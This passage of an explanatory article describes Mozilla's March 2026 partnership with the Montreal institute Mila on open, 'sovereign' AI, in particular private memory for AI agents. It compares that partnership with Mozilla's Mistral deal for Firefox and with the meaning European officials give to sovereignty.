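Besides Mistral, Mozilla has a Canadian partner in what it calls sovereign AI. In March 2026, six months before the Firefox deal, Mozilla announced a partnership with Mila, a Montreal AI research institute with more than 1,500 members. Deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded Mila, and the governments of Canada and Quebec support it. Mila (2026) described the partnership's goal as advancing "open source and sovereign AI capabilities".

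Mistral supplies a finished model for a product people can use now, while Mila and Mozilla plan to do research and publish open technology that others can build on. They will start with private memory for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for people). Mila named no budget, staff numbers or deadlines, so the project's size is hard to judge.

Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, said that "Canada can lead on AI sovereignty". Mila also hopes for cooperation between "middle powers", meaning countries other than the United States and China. On this view, Canada, France and others could share open software and models so that no single country has to build everything, and each could run them without a foreign company's permission.

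That helps explain why Mozilla can promote sovereignty with a Canadian partner in March and a French one in September. Mozilla seems to use "sovereignty" to mean that people and countries should have several real options, wherever those come from. A Canadian who can choose a French model in Firefox is better off in this sense than one who can only use Gemini. It's a reasonable goal, but European officials usually have a different one. They want to depend less on American companies, and Mozilla is an American company.

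The research with Mila could eventually affect privacy in Smart Window more than the choice of model does. If the project found a good way to create Memories on an ordinary laptop, French users could have a personalised assistant without sending their browsing history to a Mozilla server. But Mila didn't mention Smart Window in its announcement, and neither partner has promised to use the results there.
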